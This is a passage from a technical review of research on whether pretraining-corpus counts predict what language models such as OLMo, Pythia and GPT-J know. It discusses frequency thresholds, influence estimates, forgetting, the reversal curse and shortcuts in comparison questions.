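The first measure tracked accuracy best, even for models that had trained on much more than Wikipedia. This supports the original decision to count pairs and is a reason for caution about studies of closed models, which often have to use page views. A page can be popular because of a recent film while the fact in question appears in few documents. Such mismatches put some common facts in the rare group and some rare facts in the common group, so the true gap between the groups may be wider than a study based on page views suggests.

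Across LMEnt's three model sizes, going from 170 million to 1 billion parameters improved accuracy on facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 chunks, but made little difference for rarer facts. BLOOM's accuracy on rare questions did grow with size, but the BLOOM models covered a much wider range of sizes. For a model of about a billion parameters, a count below 100 is therefore a fairly good reason to expect a wrong answer.

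### From averages to single facts

All these results are averages over groups of questions, but someone checking whether a fine-tuned model already knew Dante's birthplace has only one question. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from counts whether a model would recall an individual fact. They tested an updated version of OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, each in 12 languages. For each language, they searched Dolma for documents containing the names of both the subject and the answer in that language.

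The study's main result is a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalls it, after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. The link was weak after 10,000 steps but strong after 30,000, when the model had trained on about 125 billion tokens. In Pythia, the link appeared at a similar point, 136 billion tokens, but the models and questions were different and the similarity may be a coincidence. By 50,000 steps the model answered about 80 percent of the English questions correctly, and it improved little after that.

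Liu and colleagues then looked for the best dividing line in each language. Their rule predicts that the model will recall a fact if its count is at or above the line, and won't if it is below. For English, the best line was at 108 documents, and the rule was right for 82 percent of facts. This sounds like strong support for using counts, until one looks at the errors:

18 percent of 1,197 facts ≈ 212 errors

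212 errors − 7 recalled facts below the line = 205 facts above the line that the model did not recall

In nearly all the mistakes, therefore, the fact's two names appear together in at least 108 documents, but the model got the fact wrong. Some of those documents may not state the fact.

The 82 percent also needs a comparison. In a further test, Liu and colleagues left out facts whose names are spelled the same in more than one of the languages, which left 914 in English. The model recalled 747 of them. Someone who ignored the counts and predicted "recalled" every time would have been right for 81.7 percent of these facts, and the rule was right for 82.2 percent. The same calculation for other languages, from the published numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, gives similar results:

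| Language | Facts | Best dividing line | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 914 | 108 | 82.2% | 81.7% ("recalled") |
| French | 943 | 19 | 62.4% | 60.4% ("recalled") |
| Spanish | 933 | 5 | 58.5% | 53.3% ("recalled") |
| Russian | 1,084 | 201 | 70.2% | 69.0% ("not recalled") |
| Arabic | 1,197 | 3,485 | 82.5% | 82.5% ("not recalled") |

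Spanish shows the largest gain, about 5 points. In the seven languages not listed here, the gain is about 1 point or less. In Arabic, the rule predicted that the model would recall just one of 1,197 facts.

English is also a poor test of the rule because so few of its facts are rare. The collection is full of well-known facts about capitals and continents, and only 18 of the 914 facts had fewer than 108 documents. This makes the threshold very uncertain. When Liu and colleagues repeated the calculation on random samples of the data, 95 percent of the results fell between 1 and 146 documents, so 108 is not a reliable estimate of how many documents OLMo needs to learn a fact.

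A correlation of 0.93 is compatible with a rule that barely beats a constant guess, because averaging hides the variation between facts. Suppose there are five equally large groups of facts, each with ten times as many documents as the one before, and a model recalls 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of them. The five averages lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the count, so their correlation is 1. But each individual fact is either recalled or not, and across these facts the correlation is only 0.28. The best cutoff on the count predicts recall correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a constant guess. The R² of 0.98 in the BLOOM forecast calls for the same caution, because it describes the average scores of a few models.

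Combining the languages probably inflates the correlation of 0.93 further. OLMo is much better at English than at Korean or Greek, and English names also appear together in many more documents. A plot of all 12 languages would therefore slope upwards even if frequency made no difference within any of them. Liu and colleagues also found upward trends within individual languages, so the effect is real, but the combined figure is not a good measure of its size.

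Outside English, the rule makes the opposite mistake. The model recalled 209 facts in Arabic and 384 in Catalan with counts below the line. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to knowledge that the model learned in English and could use in the other language. The model's internal states for a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it failed to recall. Many of the facts concerned continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so the model may have guessed some of them correctly. A researcher who asks a question in Catalan should also count the relevant English documents.

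For a single fact, a count is most useful as a starting estimate. The model recalled 740 of the 896 English facts at or above the line, or 83 percent. If Dante's birthplace had 5,000 documents in Dolma, and nothing else were known about it, 83 percent would be a reasonable first guess at the chance that OLMo can name the city. That estimate comes from this particular model, prompt and set of facts, and it could be quite different for obscure poets. It also leaves about a one in six chance that the model answers incorrectly, and a researcher can find out only by testing the base model.

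## Counting the evidence for skills rather than facts

Unlike Dante's birthplace, the ability to add can't be stated in a single sentence. There are about 810 billion sums of two six-digit numbers. Writing them all out at roughly ten tokens each would take about 8 trillion tokens, more than the 5.93 trillion in OLMo 3's pretraining mix. A model that can reliably add six-digit numbers must therefore have learned something more general than a list of answers, and searching for any one sum reveals little about how it learned to add.

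Dalton (2026) ran such a search for OLMo 3 7B in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The test had three sets of 98 equations, with numbers of up to two, four and six digits. Dalton looked for exact copies of them in 2.58 million public records from the model's post-training, the training done after the base model. The search found 76 of the two-digit equations, one of the four-digit ones (9999 + 1 = 10000) and none of the six-digit ones. The model could therefore have memorised most of the two-digit equations from these records, but only one of the longer ones. As Dalton points out, it could still have read the others in pretraining, which the search did not cover, or learned patterns of arithmetic from other sums.

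Translation leaves more direct traces because some documents give the same sentence in two languages. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found more than 30 million translation pairs, in at least 44 languages, in the training data of Google's model PaLM. In small-scale experiments, such text substantially affected how well a model translated, though the effect was smaller in larger models. But a model can also translate sentences that appear in none of these pairs. For most skills, researchers have to count indirect evidence rather than answers.

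### Number frequency and arithmetic

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often individual numbers appear in the Pile. They then asked GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on it, questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" They combined 100 first numbers with each second number from 1 to 50, which gives 5,000 questions for multiplication and 5,000 for addition. To compare common and rare first numbers, they calculated a performance gap:

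Δ = accuracy for the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy for the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9 percent of the multiplication questions correctly, and the accuracy gap between common and rarer numbers was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, it answered 88.2 percent correctly and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so the gap isn't simply due to numbers missing from the training data.

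Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between the two. The gap is good evidence that GPT-J had not learned a reliable method, but it doesn't show that the model was reciting answers. GPT-J had to answer without writing out its working, and people doing mental arithmetic also find some products harder than others.

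The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because each 10 percent contains only about ten numbers and the most frequent ones are probably small or round. Multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, however often each appears in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say they may not have eliminated every such factor. Comparing common and rare numbers of similar difficulty would be a fairer test.

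The gap between common and rare cases can also disappear, as it did when GPT-J converted decades to years. After eight examples, it got 99.6 percent right. The model only had to add a zero, and it seems to have learned to do this for any number. But Razeghi and colleagues warn that they may have counted the wrong terms for this task, and that even a gap of zero would not be enough to demonstrate reasoning.

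Biderman and colleagues repeated the arithmetic test on the deduplicated Pythia models, counting only the numbers in the text that each checkpoint had already read. This table gives the gap for multiplication, in percentage points, with four solved examples in the prompt:

| Training step | 160M model | 1B model | 2.8B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
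| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 (end) | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gaps on the left are small because models with fewer than a billion parameters performed poorly on arithmetic even late in training, which leaves little accuracy to vary with frequency. The small gaps therefore don't show that small models generalise better. A model that got every product right would have no gap either. The gap is largest in a model that has learned part of the task, so researchers should always report it with overall accuracy. In the two larger models, the gap grew as training went on, which suggests that they learned to multiply common numbers before rare ones.

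### When frequency provides a shortcut

A model can also use frequency to get answers right without having the skill. In the comparison questions that Chan and colleagues studied, such as whether France or Brazil is larger, the country with more mentions in OLMo 2's corpus is often the larger one (the correlation between log mentions and log area is 0.62). So a model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country will do fairly well.

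Asking a model which of two countries is smaller can show whether it is comparing them or just choosing the name that appears more often in its training data. Chan and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on nine kinds of comparison, asking for the larger item in one version and the smaller in another. At the earliest checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. A researcher who had asked only for the larger item could have mistaken this reliance on frequency for an ability to compare.

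The amount of relevant text also matters. When the artificial examples added for the small models made up 0.01 percent of the 1.1 billion training tokens, or about 110,000 tokens, the models never learned to compare countries by area, but at 0.1 percent they did. Finding a few examples of a skill in a corpus is therefore weak evidence that a model learned it.

A researcher also cannot apply a threshold from one model to another. The OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the same mix, so a search of it would return the same documents for all three. But the 13B model began to compare areas correctly after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32B model after about 400 billion, while the 7B model had not learned to do so by the end of its main pretraining.

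### Counting pairs of related phrases

Individual numbers are a crude measure of the text relevant to a skill. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, instead count pairs of phrases that link a task's questions to its answers. Suppose that a translation test includes the German sentence "Das rote Haus ist alt" and its English translation, "The red house is old". With two-word phrases, the method works like this:

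1. List every two-word phrase in each sentence.
2. Convert the phrases into vectors and keep the pairs whose vectors are similar enough. "Rote Haus" and "red house" stay together, while "rote Haus" and "is old" do not.
3. Count the documents in the Pile that contain both phrases of a pair.
4. Divide by the number of times the German phrase appears.

If "rote Haus" appears 400 times and 60 documents contain both phrases, the result is

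P(red house | rote Haus) = 60 ÷ 400 = 0.15

As in other co-occurrence counts, the two phrases can be far apart in a document. Wang and colleagues used WIMBD to count the pairs because infini-gram's approximate counts sometimes missed rare pairs.

They applied the method to Pythia models and four tests: translation into or from six European languages, TriviaQA, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words). Performance on all four rose with the number of matching pairs, but only in models with more than 410 million parameters. Smaller models scored close to zero on translation and trivia, however many matching pairs there were.

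This trend is weaker evidence for translation than for trivia. The translation results compare whole languages, so they rest on only six data points, from Hungarian with the fewest pairs to French with the most. A corpus with more French–English pairs probably also has more French of every kind. Briakou and colleagues found this link in PaLM's data, where the amount of bilingual text for a language closely followed the amount of monolingual text in that language. Pythia's better results on French may therefore come from more French text overall rather than more translations.

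Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at the model's probabilities. For each pair in the test, they compared the corpus probability, such as the 0.15 above, with the probability that the model gives to "red house" when it reaches that point in the correct translation. Their measure, distributional memorization, is the Spearman correlation between the two, which compares rankings:

Mem = ρ(log P_corpus, log P_model)

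A value of 1 would mean that the model and the corpus rank all the pairs in the same order, while a value near 0 would mean that the corpus counts don't help predict the model's probabilities.

| Test | Correlation, using three-word phrases where it was significant | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 | Correlation rises |
| MMLU, questions that mostly need knowledge | Above 0.25 | Correlation falls |
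| MMLU, questions that mostly need reasoning | Lower than for knowledge questions | Correlation falls |
| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that appear nowhere in the Pile |
| GSM8K | Not significant | Rankings agree less with the corpus |

The trivia result fits what other studies found about factual recall. For translation, the larger models did better while producing more phrase pairs that are not in the Pile, which is reasonable evidence that they were not copying stored translations. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models transferred translation skills from one language to another.

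The GSM8K result is much less informative. Wang and colleagues describe a low correlation as generalization, but a model that guessed would also have a low correlation. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of these problems, so the researchers had to score how closely the models' working resembled the correct working. Those scores can't show how a model reasons when it succeeds. The researchers checked for long matching phrases and found none, but the corpus could still contain reworded copies of the test problems.

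They also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for each test using phrases that were either more or less common in the training text. All five models did better on TriviaQA with the more common wording, by between 0.3 and 19 percentage points. On GSM8K, all five did slightly better with the less common wording, but by no more than 1.6 points. The difference between the tests could come from the particular prompts that GPT-4o wrote.

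### Estimating the influence of a document

A count depends only on the text, so it is the same for every model trained on that text. An influence estimate also depends on the model, because it predicts how the probability of a particular response would change if one document had more or less weight in training. Retraining the model with that document reweighted would give the exact answer, but repeating this for millions of documents is impossible in practice.

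Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an approximation:

influence(*x*) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*x*, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *f* is the log-probability the model gives its response, and *L* is its loss on document *x*. Each ∇ is a gradient, which describes how small changes in the parameters would affect *f* or *L*. The influence is positive if training on the document would make the response more likely. The matrix H adjusts for how changes to the parameters would affect the loss on the rest of the training data. An influence of 1 means the document raises the log-probability by 1, making the response about 2.7 times as likely.

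Every document has to pass through the model, so ranking a whole corpus for one question would take about as much computing as pretraining, whereas infini-gram can count a phrase in milliseconds. Ruis and colleagues therefore used a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, drawn from throughout training. A sample that size would cover only 0.06 percent of OLMo 2's pretraining mix. They also had to hold the gradients for all the questions in memory, which limited them to about 80 questions per model.

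They studied two versions of Command R, a model from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The rest required simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. For each question, the researchers looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents:

| | 7B model | 35B model |
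|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Answers found for reasoning questions | 2 | 0 |

The researchers think the lower figure for the larger model reflects its more obscure factual questions. In a random part of the sample, they found the result of at least one step for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, so the mathematical answers were not simply missing. The documents containing these results did not rank among the most influential.

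The influential documents for mathematics often showed a method instead. For slopes, they included a JavaScript function that calculates (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) and a textbook exercise with the same formula. Documents that explained or implemented the calculation appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents influential for one slope question tended to be influential for others with different numbers, while most pairs of factual questions had no such overlap. Ruis and colleagues say the mathematics documents provide procedural knowledge.

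The models might instead depend on rare documents containing the exact answers, which the small sample could have missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since many of the influential documents were clearly relevant. They also tested questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly did not find the same overlap. Their results are good evidence about simple calculations, but not about long proofs or other kinds of reasoning. The study also left out the influence of the fine-tuning data.

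Wang and colleagues ran a check on Pythia that took less compute. They added up the similarity between gradients at several checkpoints for 50 documents per test item. Relevant documents had the most influence on trivia answers and the least on translation. Documents with both phrases of a pair had more influence than those with only the answer phrase. This supports counting pairs, although 50 documents per item is a very small sample.

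Influence estimates can also point to the wrong documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compared eight influence methods with BM25, a word-matching formula, on a task called function bindings, in which the correct source documents are known. When the researchers added distracting documents, BM25 scored between 0.94 and 0.99 for finding the right documents, and no influence method scored above 0.10. EK-FAC, the method Ruis and colleagues used, scored between 0.01 and 0.10. This was one artificial task, and word matching would probably do worse where relevant documents share few words with the question. Still, the result is a good reason to read the documents an influence method ranks highly and compare them with ordinary search results.

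### What a search can establish about a skill

Changing the corpus gives stronger evidence. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09 percent of the training data for OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model with synthetic mathematics problems and trained the model again. The new model was clearly better than the original at such problems. The solutions in its training data had at most 10 steps, but it also solved harder problems, including one that needed 11. A search for that problem would have found nothing, even though the model had learned the method from its corpus.

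Researchers who can't retrain a model should therefore search for the method as well as the test problems. For slopes, they could search for the formula, code that implements it with different variable names, and worked examples with other numbers. They would then read a sample of the hits, as they would for a fact. This could support a claim such as "the corpus contains at least 200 documents that show how to calculate a slope, and an exact search found none of the test problems". The model then had an opportunity to learn the skill in pretraining, but it may not have done so. Finding no demonstrations would be even weaker evidence that the skill is new, because a model could combine what it learned from algebra and code.

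Reading OLMo 3's training recipe answers part of the question without a search. Ettinger and colleagues list about 19 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics, 20 billion of code and about 8 billion of written-out reasoning in the 100-billion-token midtraining mix. Anyone who says that later fine-tuning taught OLMo 3 to do mathematics has to explain why the model had not already learned it from this text.

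The most direct test is to give the base model new problems, with a few solved examples to show the format. Random six-digit sums are useful because a corpus can contain only a small fraction of them. If the base model gets most of them right, it could already add before fine-tuning. If it fails, it may lack the skill or may need to write out its working first.

Dalton's experiments show why the written working matters. A simple classifier could use OLMo 3's internal state to identify the carries in a sum about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after the later reinforcement learning. But when Dalton gave each version of the model working written by another, the final version's working led to the most correct answers, whichever version read it. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the written steps more than the model's internal record of the carries. Dalton did not test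 the base model, so the experiments can't show how much of this skill came from pretraining.

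## When the text is present but the model does not know it

Models often fail to give facts that their pretraining corpus states many times. In the 12-language test, OLMo-7B missed about 205 English facts that each had more than 108 matching documents. Some of those documents may not have stated the fact, but a model may not learn a fact even when its corpus is confirmed to state it. In the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had not stored 85 percent of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version had not stored 23 percent, although both had very probably trained on Wikipedia.

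### Watching a model learn and forget

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added invented facts to OLMo's training data. They had GPT-4 write passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so the model could not have read about them before. They resumed pretraining from saved checkpoints on the usual data, with the passages mixed in. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either in the same words or paraphrased. In another version, each appeared only once.

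At each step, the researchers measured the log-probability that the model gave to the missing words in a set of test sentences. Some of these sentences came straight from the passage, some reworded it, and some required combining several of its statements. The probability rose within a few steps of each exposure and then fell again. To describe the fall, they calculated how much of the gain was left *t* steps after the peak that followed the last exposure:

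R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the missing words, so R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model has lost the whole gain. R fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of *t*, so the model lost about as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

Exact copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but the model usually forgot them faster. About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the gains were similar. Ten copies of one web page may therefore have no more lasting effect than ten paraphrases. The difference in forgetting was small, though, and at the latest checkpoint it reversed for the sentences that combined several statements.

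A model can build on earlier exposures to a fact only if the next one arrives before the gain has disappeared. Chang, Park and colleagues call the longest gap that allows this the learnability threshold. They suggest that models fail to learn long-tail facts because the gaps between exposures are longer than the threshold. They estimated it by extending their fitted lines, and note that the real threshold probably varies from fact to fact.

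Most facts appear far less often than once every 100 steps. Chan and colleagues list the last main pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B at step 928,646. A fact would have to be in about 9,300 passages to appear every 100 steps throughout that run. A fact in ten passages would appear once every 93,000 steps on average.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested the effect of spacing. They pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and inserted examples of an artificial task, comparing tokens according to an arbitrary order. In some runs one example appeared in every batch, and in others 100 examples appeared together every 100 batches, so the total was the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but the models learned the task less well when the gaps were long.

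Larger models kept more of what they had learned from the rare examples between exposures. In smaller models, updates from ordinary text changed the same parameters and overwrote what the rare examples had taught. The models were learning a rule rather than a fact, so the results may not apply exactly to facts, but they suggest that ten passages about Dante could be enough for a large model to learn from and too few for a small one trained on the same text.

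A researcher can look for forgetting by comparing checkpoints from before and after the model trained on each passage. If the probability the model gives to "Florence" rises after a passage and then falls, the model probably learned something and forgot it. Pythia's 1,000-step gaps between checkpoints can hide much of the rise from a single passage.

### How many exposures are enough?

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, including paraphrases of four invented texts. A program adjusted the number of paraphrases during training. Every 1,000 steps, it measured the probability the model gave to the correct answers to questions about these texts. It inserted more paraphrases if the probability was below a steadily rising target and fewer if it was above. By the end it had inserted 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million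 per text, and the model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly.

If each paraphrase was a few hundred tokens long, this comes to more than 10,000 exposures per text. That isn't the minimum needed to teach the facts, because the program was designed to produce a steady rise over the whole run. Bordt and Pawelczyk also think their paraphrases, written by the small model GPT-4.1 nano, may have been less informative than natural text.

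In the same training run, the researchers inserted benchmark questions with their correct answers, spread evenly through training. Questions that appeared four times raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, while those that appeared 144 times raised it by 19 points. When the researchers inserted questions only early in the run, the model had lost most of the benefit by the end. An exact search would find all four copies of each question in the first group, even though they hardly improved the model's answers.

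Some facts need far fewer exposures. The evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues and their work on linear formulas for relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. If one formula works for nearly all of a relation's pairs, the model has a linear representation of it:

o ≈ W s + b

For "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", *s* is the model's internal state after processing "Miles Davis", and *o* is its state just before it produces "trumpet". The matrix W and the vector *b* are the same for every musician, and the researchers estimated them from eight examples. They then used the formula to change the model's state for Miles Davis and checked whether it produced "guitar" instead. They counted a relation as almost perfectly linear if such changes worked more than 90 percent of the time.

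OLMo-7B reached this level consistently at about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair on average, GPT-J at 2,000 and OLMo-1B at 4,000. These numbers describe how a model represents a whole relation, not how many co-occurrences it needs to recall one pair. With five solved examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B correctly named the constellation that a star belongs to 84 percent of the time, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average and the formula worked for just 44 percent of the pairs.

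A formula can also work before the model answers well. For foods and their countries of origin, the formula worked 65 percent of the time when the model's accuracy was 42 percent, although the gap closed later in training. Asking the same model about the birthplaces of other poets with around 50 passages is a more useful way to judge whether 50 passages are enough for it to know Dante's birthplace than applying a threshold from a study of different facts.

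### Names, pronouns and very common facts

The model can also learn less from a passage that doesn't name the people or places it describes. Gottesman and colleagues could measure this because LMEnt's labels cover indirect mentions such as "he" or "the 47th president". For each PopQA question, they calculated the share of relevant training steps in which the text explicitly named both the subject and the answer. Among facts that appeared in more than 1,000 chunks, this share was clearly higher for questions the model answered correctly. The difference was slight for less common facts. There was no difference for facts that appeared in up to ten chunks, because every relevant step named both the subject and the answer.

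This result is only a correlation, and pages that keep repeating full names may differ in other ways, such as being lists or short reference articles. Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing indirect mentions with names and retraining, which would show whether the names themselves matter. In the meantime, a researcher can report explicit and indirect mentions separately. If most of the hits for Dante and Florence refer to them as "he" and "the city", the count is weaker evidence that the model knows the connection between them.

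LMEnt's checkpoints also show that models forget common facts. LMEnt tested its 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and grouped the facts that had appeared in each interval by the number of chunks that contained them. The model forgot 5.2 percent of the facts in more than 1,000 chunks, answering correctly at one checkpoint and failing at the next. It learned 8 percent of the facts in one to ten chunks.

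Overall, the model still learned common facts better, so it also had more of them to forget. Some of the changes may be minor, because a small update can reverse the order of two almost equally probable answers. Testing several late checkpoints instead of one, and recording the probability of the correct answer, would distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it answers inconsistently.

### Facts that the model can recite but not use

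Variety of wording can matter more than the number of passages. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite an invented biography after training on only one version of it, but they could rarely answer questions about it. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to extract the facts from the models' internal states. When the biographies came in several versions, the person's name was almost enough for a classifier to find the birth city. With only one version, the information was spread over the other words of the biography, so the name in a question didn't retrieve it.

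The problem may be less severe in a real corpus. When the researchers included many versions of some people's biographies, the model also became much better at answering questions about people with only one version. A web corpus contains thousands of well-documented people who could have the same effect. Including questions about half the people in pretraining also helped: the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. OLMo 3's midtraining contains billions of tokens of questions and answers, so its base models may be better at using facts that appear in only one wording in their training data.

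A researcher can check for this by combining the completion test with an ordinary question. If the model completes the training passage with "Florence" but fails to answer "Where was Dante born?", it has memorised the text without being able to use the fact. Grouping hits by wording also helps, since 200 copies of one biography count as a single wording.

Fine-tuning can make facts easier or harder for a model to produce. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), a model's score on open-ended TriviaQA questions fell from 63.1 to 43.8 percent after fine-tuning, but its multiple-choice score on the same facts hardly changed. The first token of the correct answer was also the model's top choice about as often as before. The scoring required an exact match, so part of the fall could come from a change in how the model phrased its answers. Either way, someone who saw only the open-ended score would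 think the model had lost many facts it could still recognise.

### The order of the two names

A co-occurrence count treats "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" as the same evidence. They train a model differently, because it learns to predict each word from the words before it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact but always kept the name and the description in the same order. These are the largest model's scores by exact match:

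| Order in the training text | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For the facts that began with a name, the researchers also gave the model the description and measured the probability it assigned to the correct name. That probability was no higher than for a random name from the training set, so the model wasn't simply failing to output something it had learned. Paraphrasing had solved the problem with the biographies, but it didn't help here because the paraphrases still put the name before the description.

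The researchers used fine-tuning because pretraining would have cost too much. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that the problem remains even after training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. They also trained models on text with the words in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same compute, these models did far better on reversed questions than models with ordinary training.

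Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. They suspect that the training text rarely puts the parent first. They could not check this in GPT-4's corpus, but researchers can count the two orders separately for a model whose corpus has been released. If 40 passages put Tom Cruise first and none puts his mother first, the search is good evidence that the model could name his mother but very little evidence that it could name her son.

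Even a yes-or-no question can depend on the order of the names. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, studied relations that work both ways, such as being married or being siblings. They counted names in Dolma and chose pairs with one common name (at least 100,000 mentions) and one rare name (up to 1,000). They then asked OLMo 2 questions such as "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?" and the same question with the names swapped. They tried up to 36 combinations of alternative names and accepted a "yes" to any of them. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model recognised the fact:

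| Relation | Common name first | Rare name first | Both names common, in either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 70.9% | 45.0% | About 67% |
| Sibling | 78.6% | 67.5% | 78% |
| Twin towns | 17.6% | 11.0% | 23% |
| Shared border | 14.7% | 14.1% | About 67% |

The order made no significant difference when both names were common. He and colleagues think the order matters when only one name is common because well-known people and places usually come first in sentences, so the model has seen more examples that go from a common name to a rare one.

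Because all the facts in the test were true, a model that tends to answer "yes" whenever a question begins with a famous name would produce the same pattern without knowing who is related to whom. Adding false questions, such as whether Diego Maradona has a sibling with some other rare name, would test for this. The counts are also approximate, since OLMo 2's main pretraining used a different mix from Dolma. This probably matters little for groups as far apart as 1,000 and 100,000 mentions.

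### Right answers without the knowledge

A model can also get questions right without using the facts they ask about. In Chan and colleagues' comparison questions, it may choose a country by its frequency in the corpus or its position in the question instead of comparing areas. A question about France and Brazil can help show whether the model relies on frequency, because the corpus mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil 67 million times, but Brazil is about 15 times larger.

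To find out which strategy best explained a model's choices, the researchers fitted a logistic regression at each checkpoint:

P(model picks A) = σ(w₀ + w₁ log(Cₜ(A) / Cₜ(B)) + w₂ log(v_A / v_B))

A is the first country in the question and B the second. Cₜ is the number of mentions of a country that the model has read by step *t*, *v* is the country's area, and σ is the logistic function. The weight w₁ measures how strongly the choices follow frequency, and w₂ how strongly they follow area. The constant w₀ measures any preference for one position. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so a preference for a particular country could not be mistaken for a preference for a position.

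They then removed each part of the formula in turn and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices, a loss they call the drop-one accuracy. By this measure, all four OLMo 2 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, shifted from relying on frequency to relying on position, but only the two largest went on to rely on area.

Larger countries also tend to have more mentions, so frequency and area may predict many of the same choices. Removing either one from the regression would then make little difference, and the measure could understate the importance of both. This may have happened with the 7-billion-parameter model. According to the regression, it never learned to compare areas, yet it got 64.7 percent of the pairs right at the end of its main pretraining. Each pair appears in both orders, so choosing by position alone would give exactly 50 percent. The model must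 therefore have been using some information about the countries.

Asking in both orders exposes the position shortcut without any regression. These are results for OLMo 2 32B:

| Comparison | Training so far | Choice depends on position | Correct in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was born more recently | 84 billion tokens | 72.6% | 19.5% | 7.9% |
| Which university has more students | 5 trillion tokens | 37.5% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
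| Which country is larger | 5 trillion tokens | 12.8% | 78.1% | 9.1% |

If the choice depends on position, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other. Scoring each order separately therefore gives it half the credit for those pairs. For the universities this comes to

53.2 + 37.5 ÷ 2 ≈ 72 percent

although the model chose correctly in both orders for only 53 percent of pairs. Researchers should count a pair as correct only if the model gets it right both ways.

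Swapping the order of the names does not expose the frequency shortcut, because a model that always picks France over Brazil will do so in either order. To detect the shortcut, a researcher can separately score the pairs whose correct answer is the less frequently mentioned name. In the 163-million-parameter models that Chan and colleagues trained, early accuracy was high only when the correct country appeared in the text much more often than the other. The gap shrank with training but did not disappear.

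There is good evidence that the uneven number of mentions causes the early preference. The preference became much weaker when the training text mentioned all countries about equally often, although that text also covered different subjects, which could have affected the result. A fair test of whether a model knows the areas of countries should therefore include many pairs like France and Brazil. A pair like China and Luxembourg is of very little use, because China is both larger and mentioned far more often in the corpus (441 million times against 6.8 million).

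## When no match is found but the model knows it

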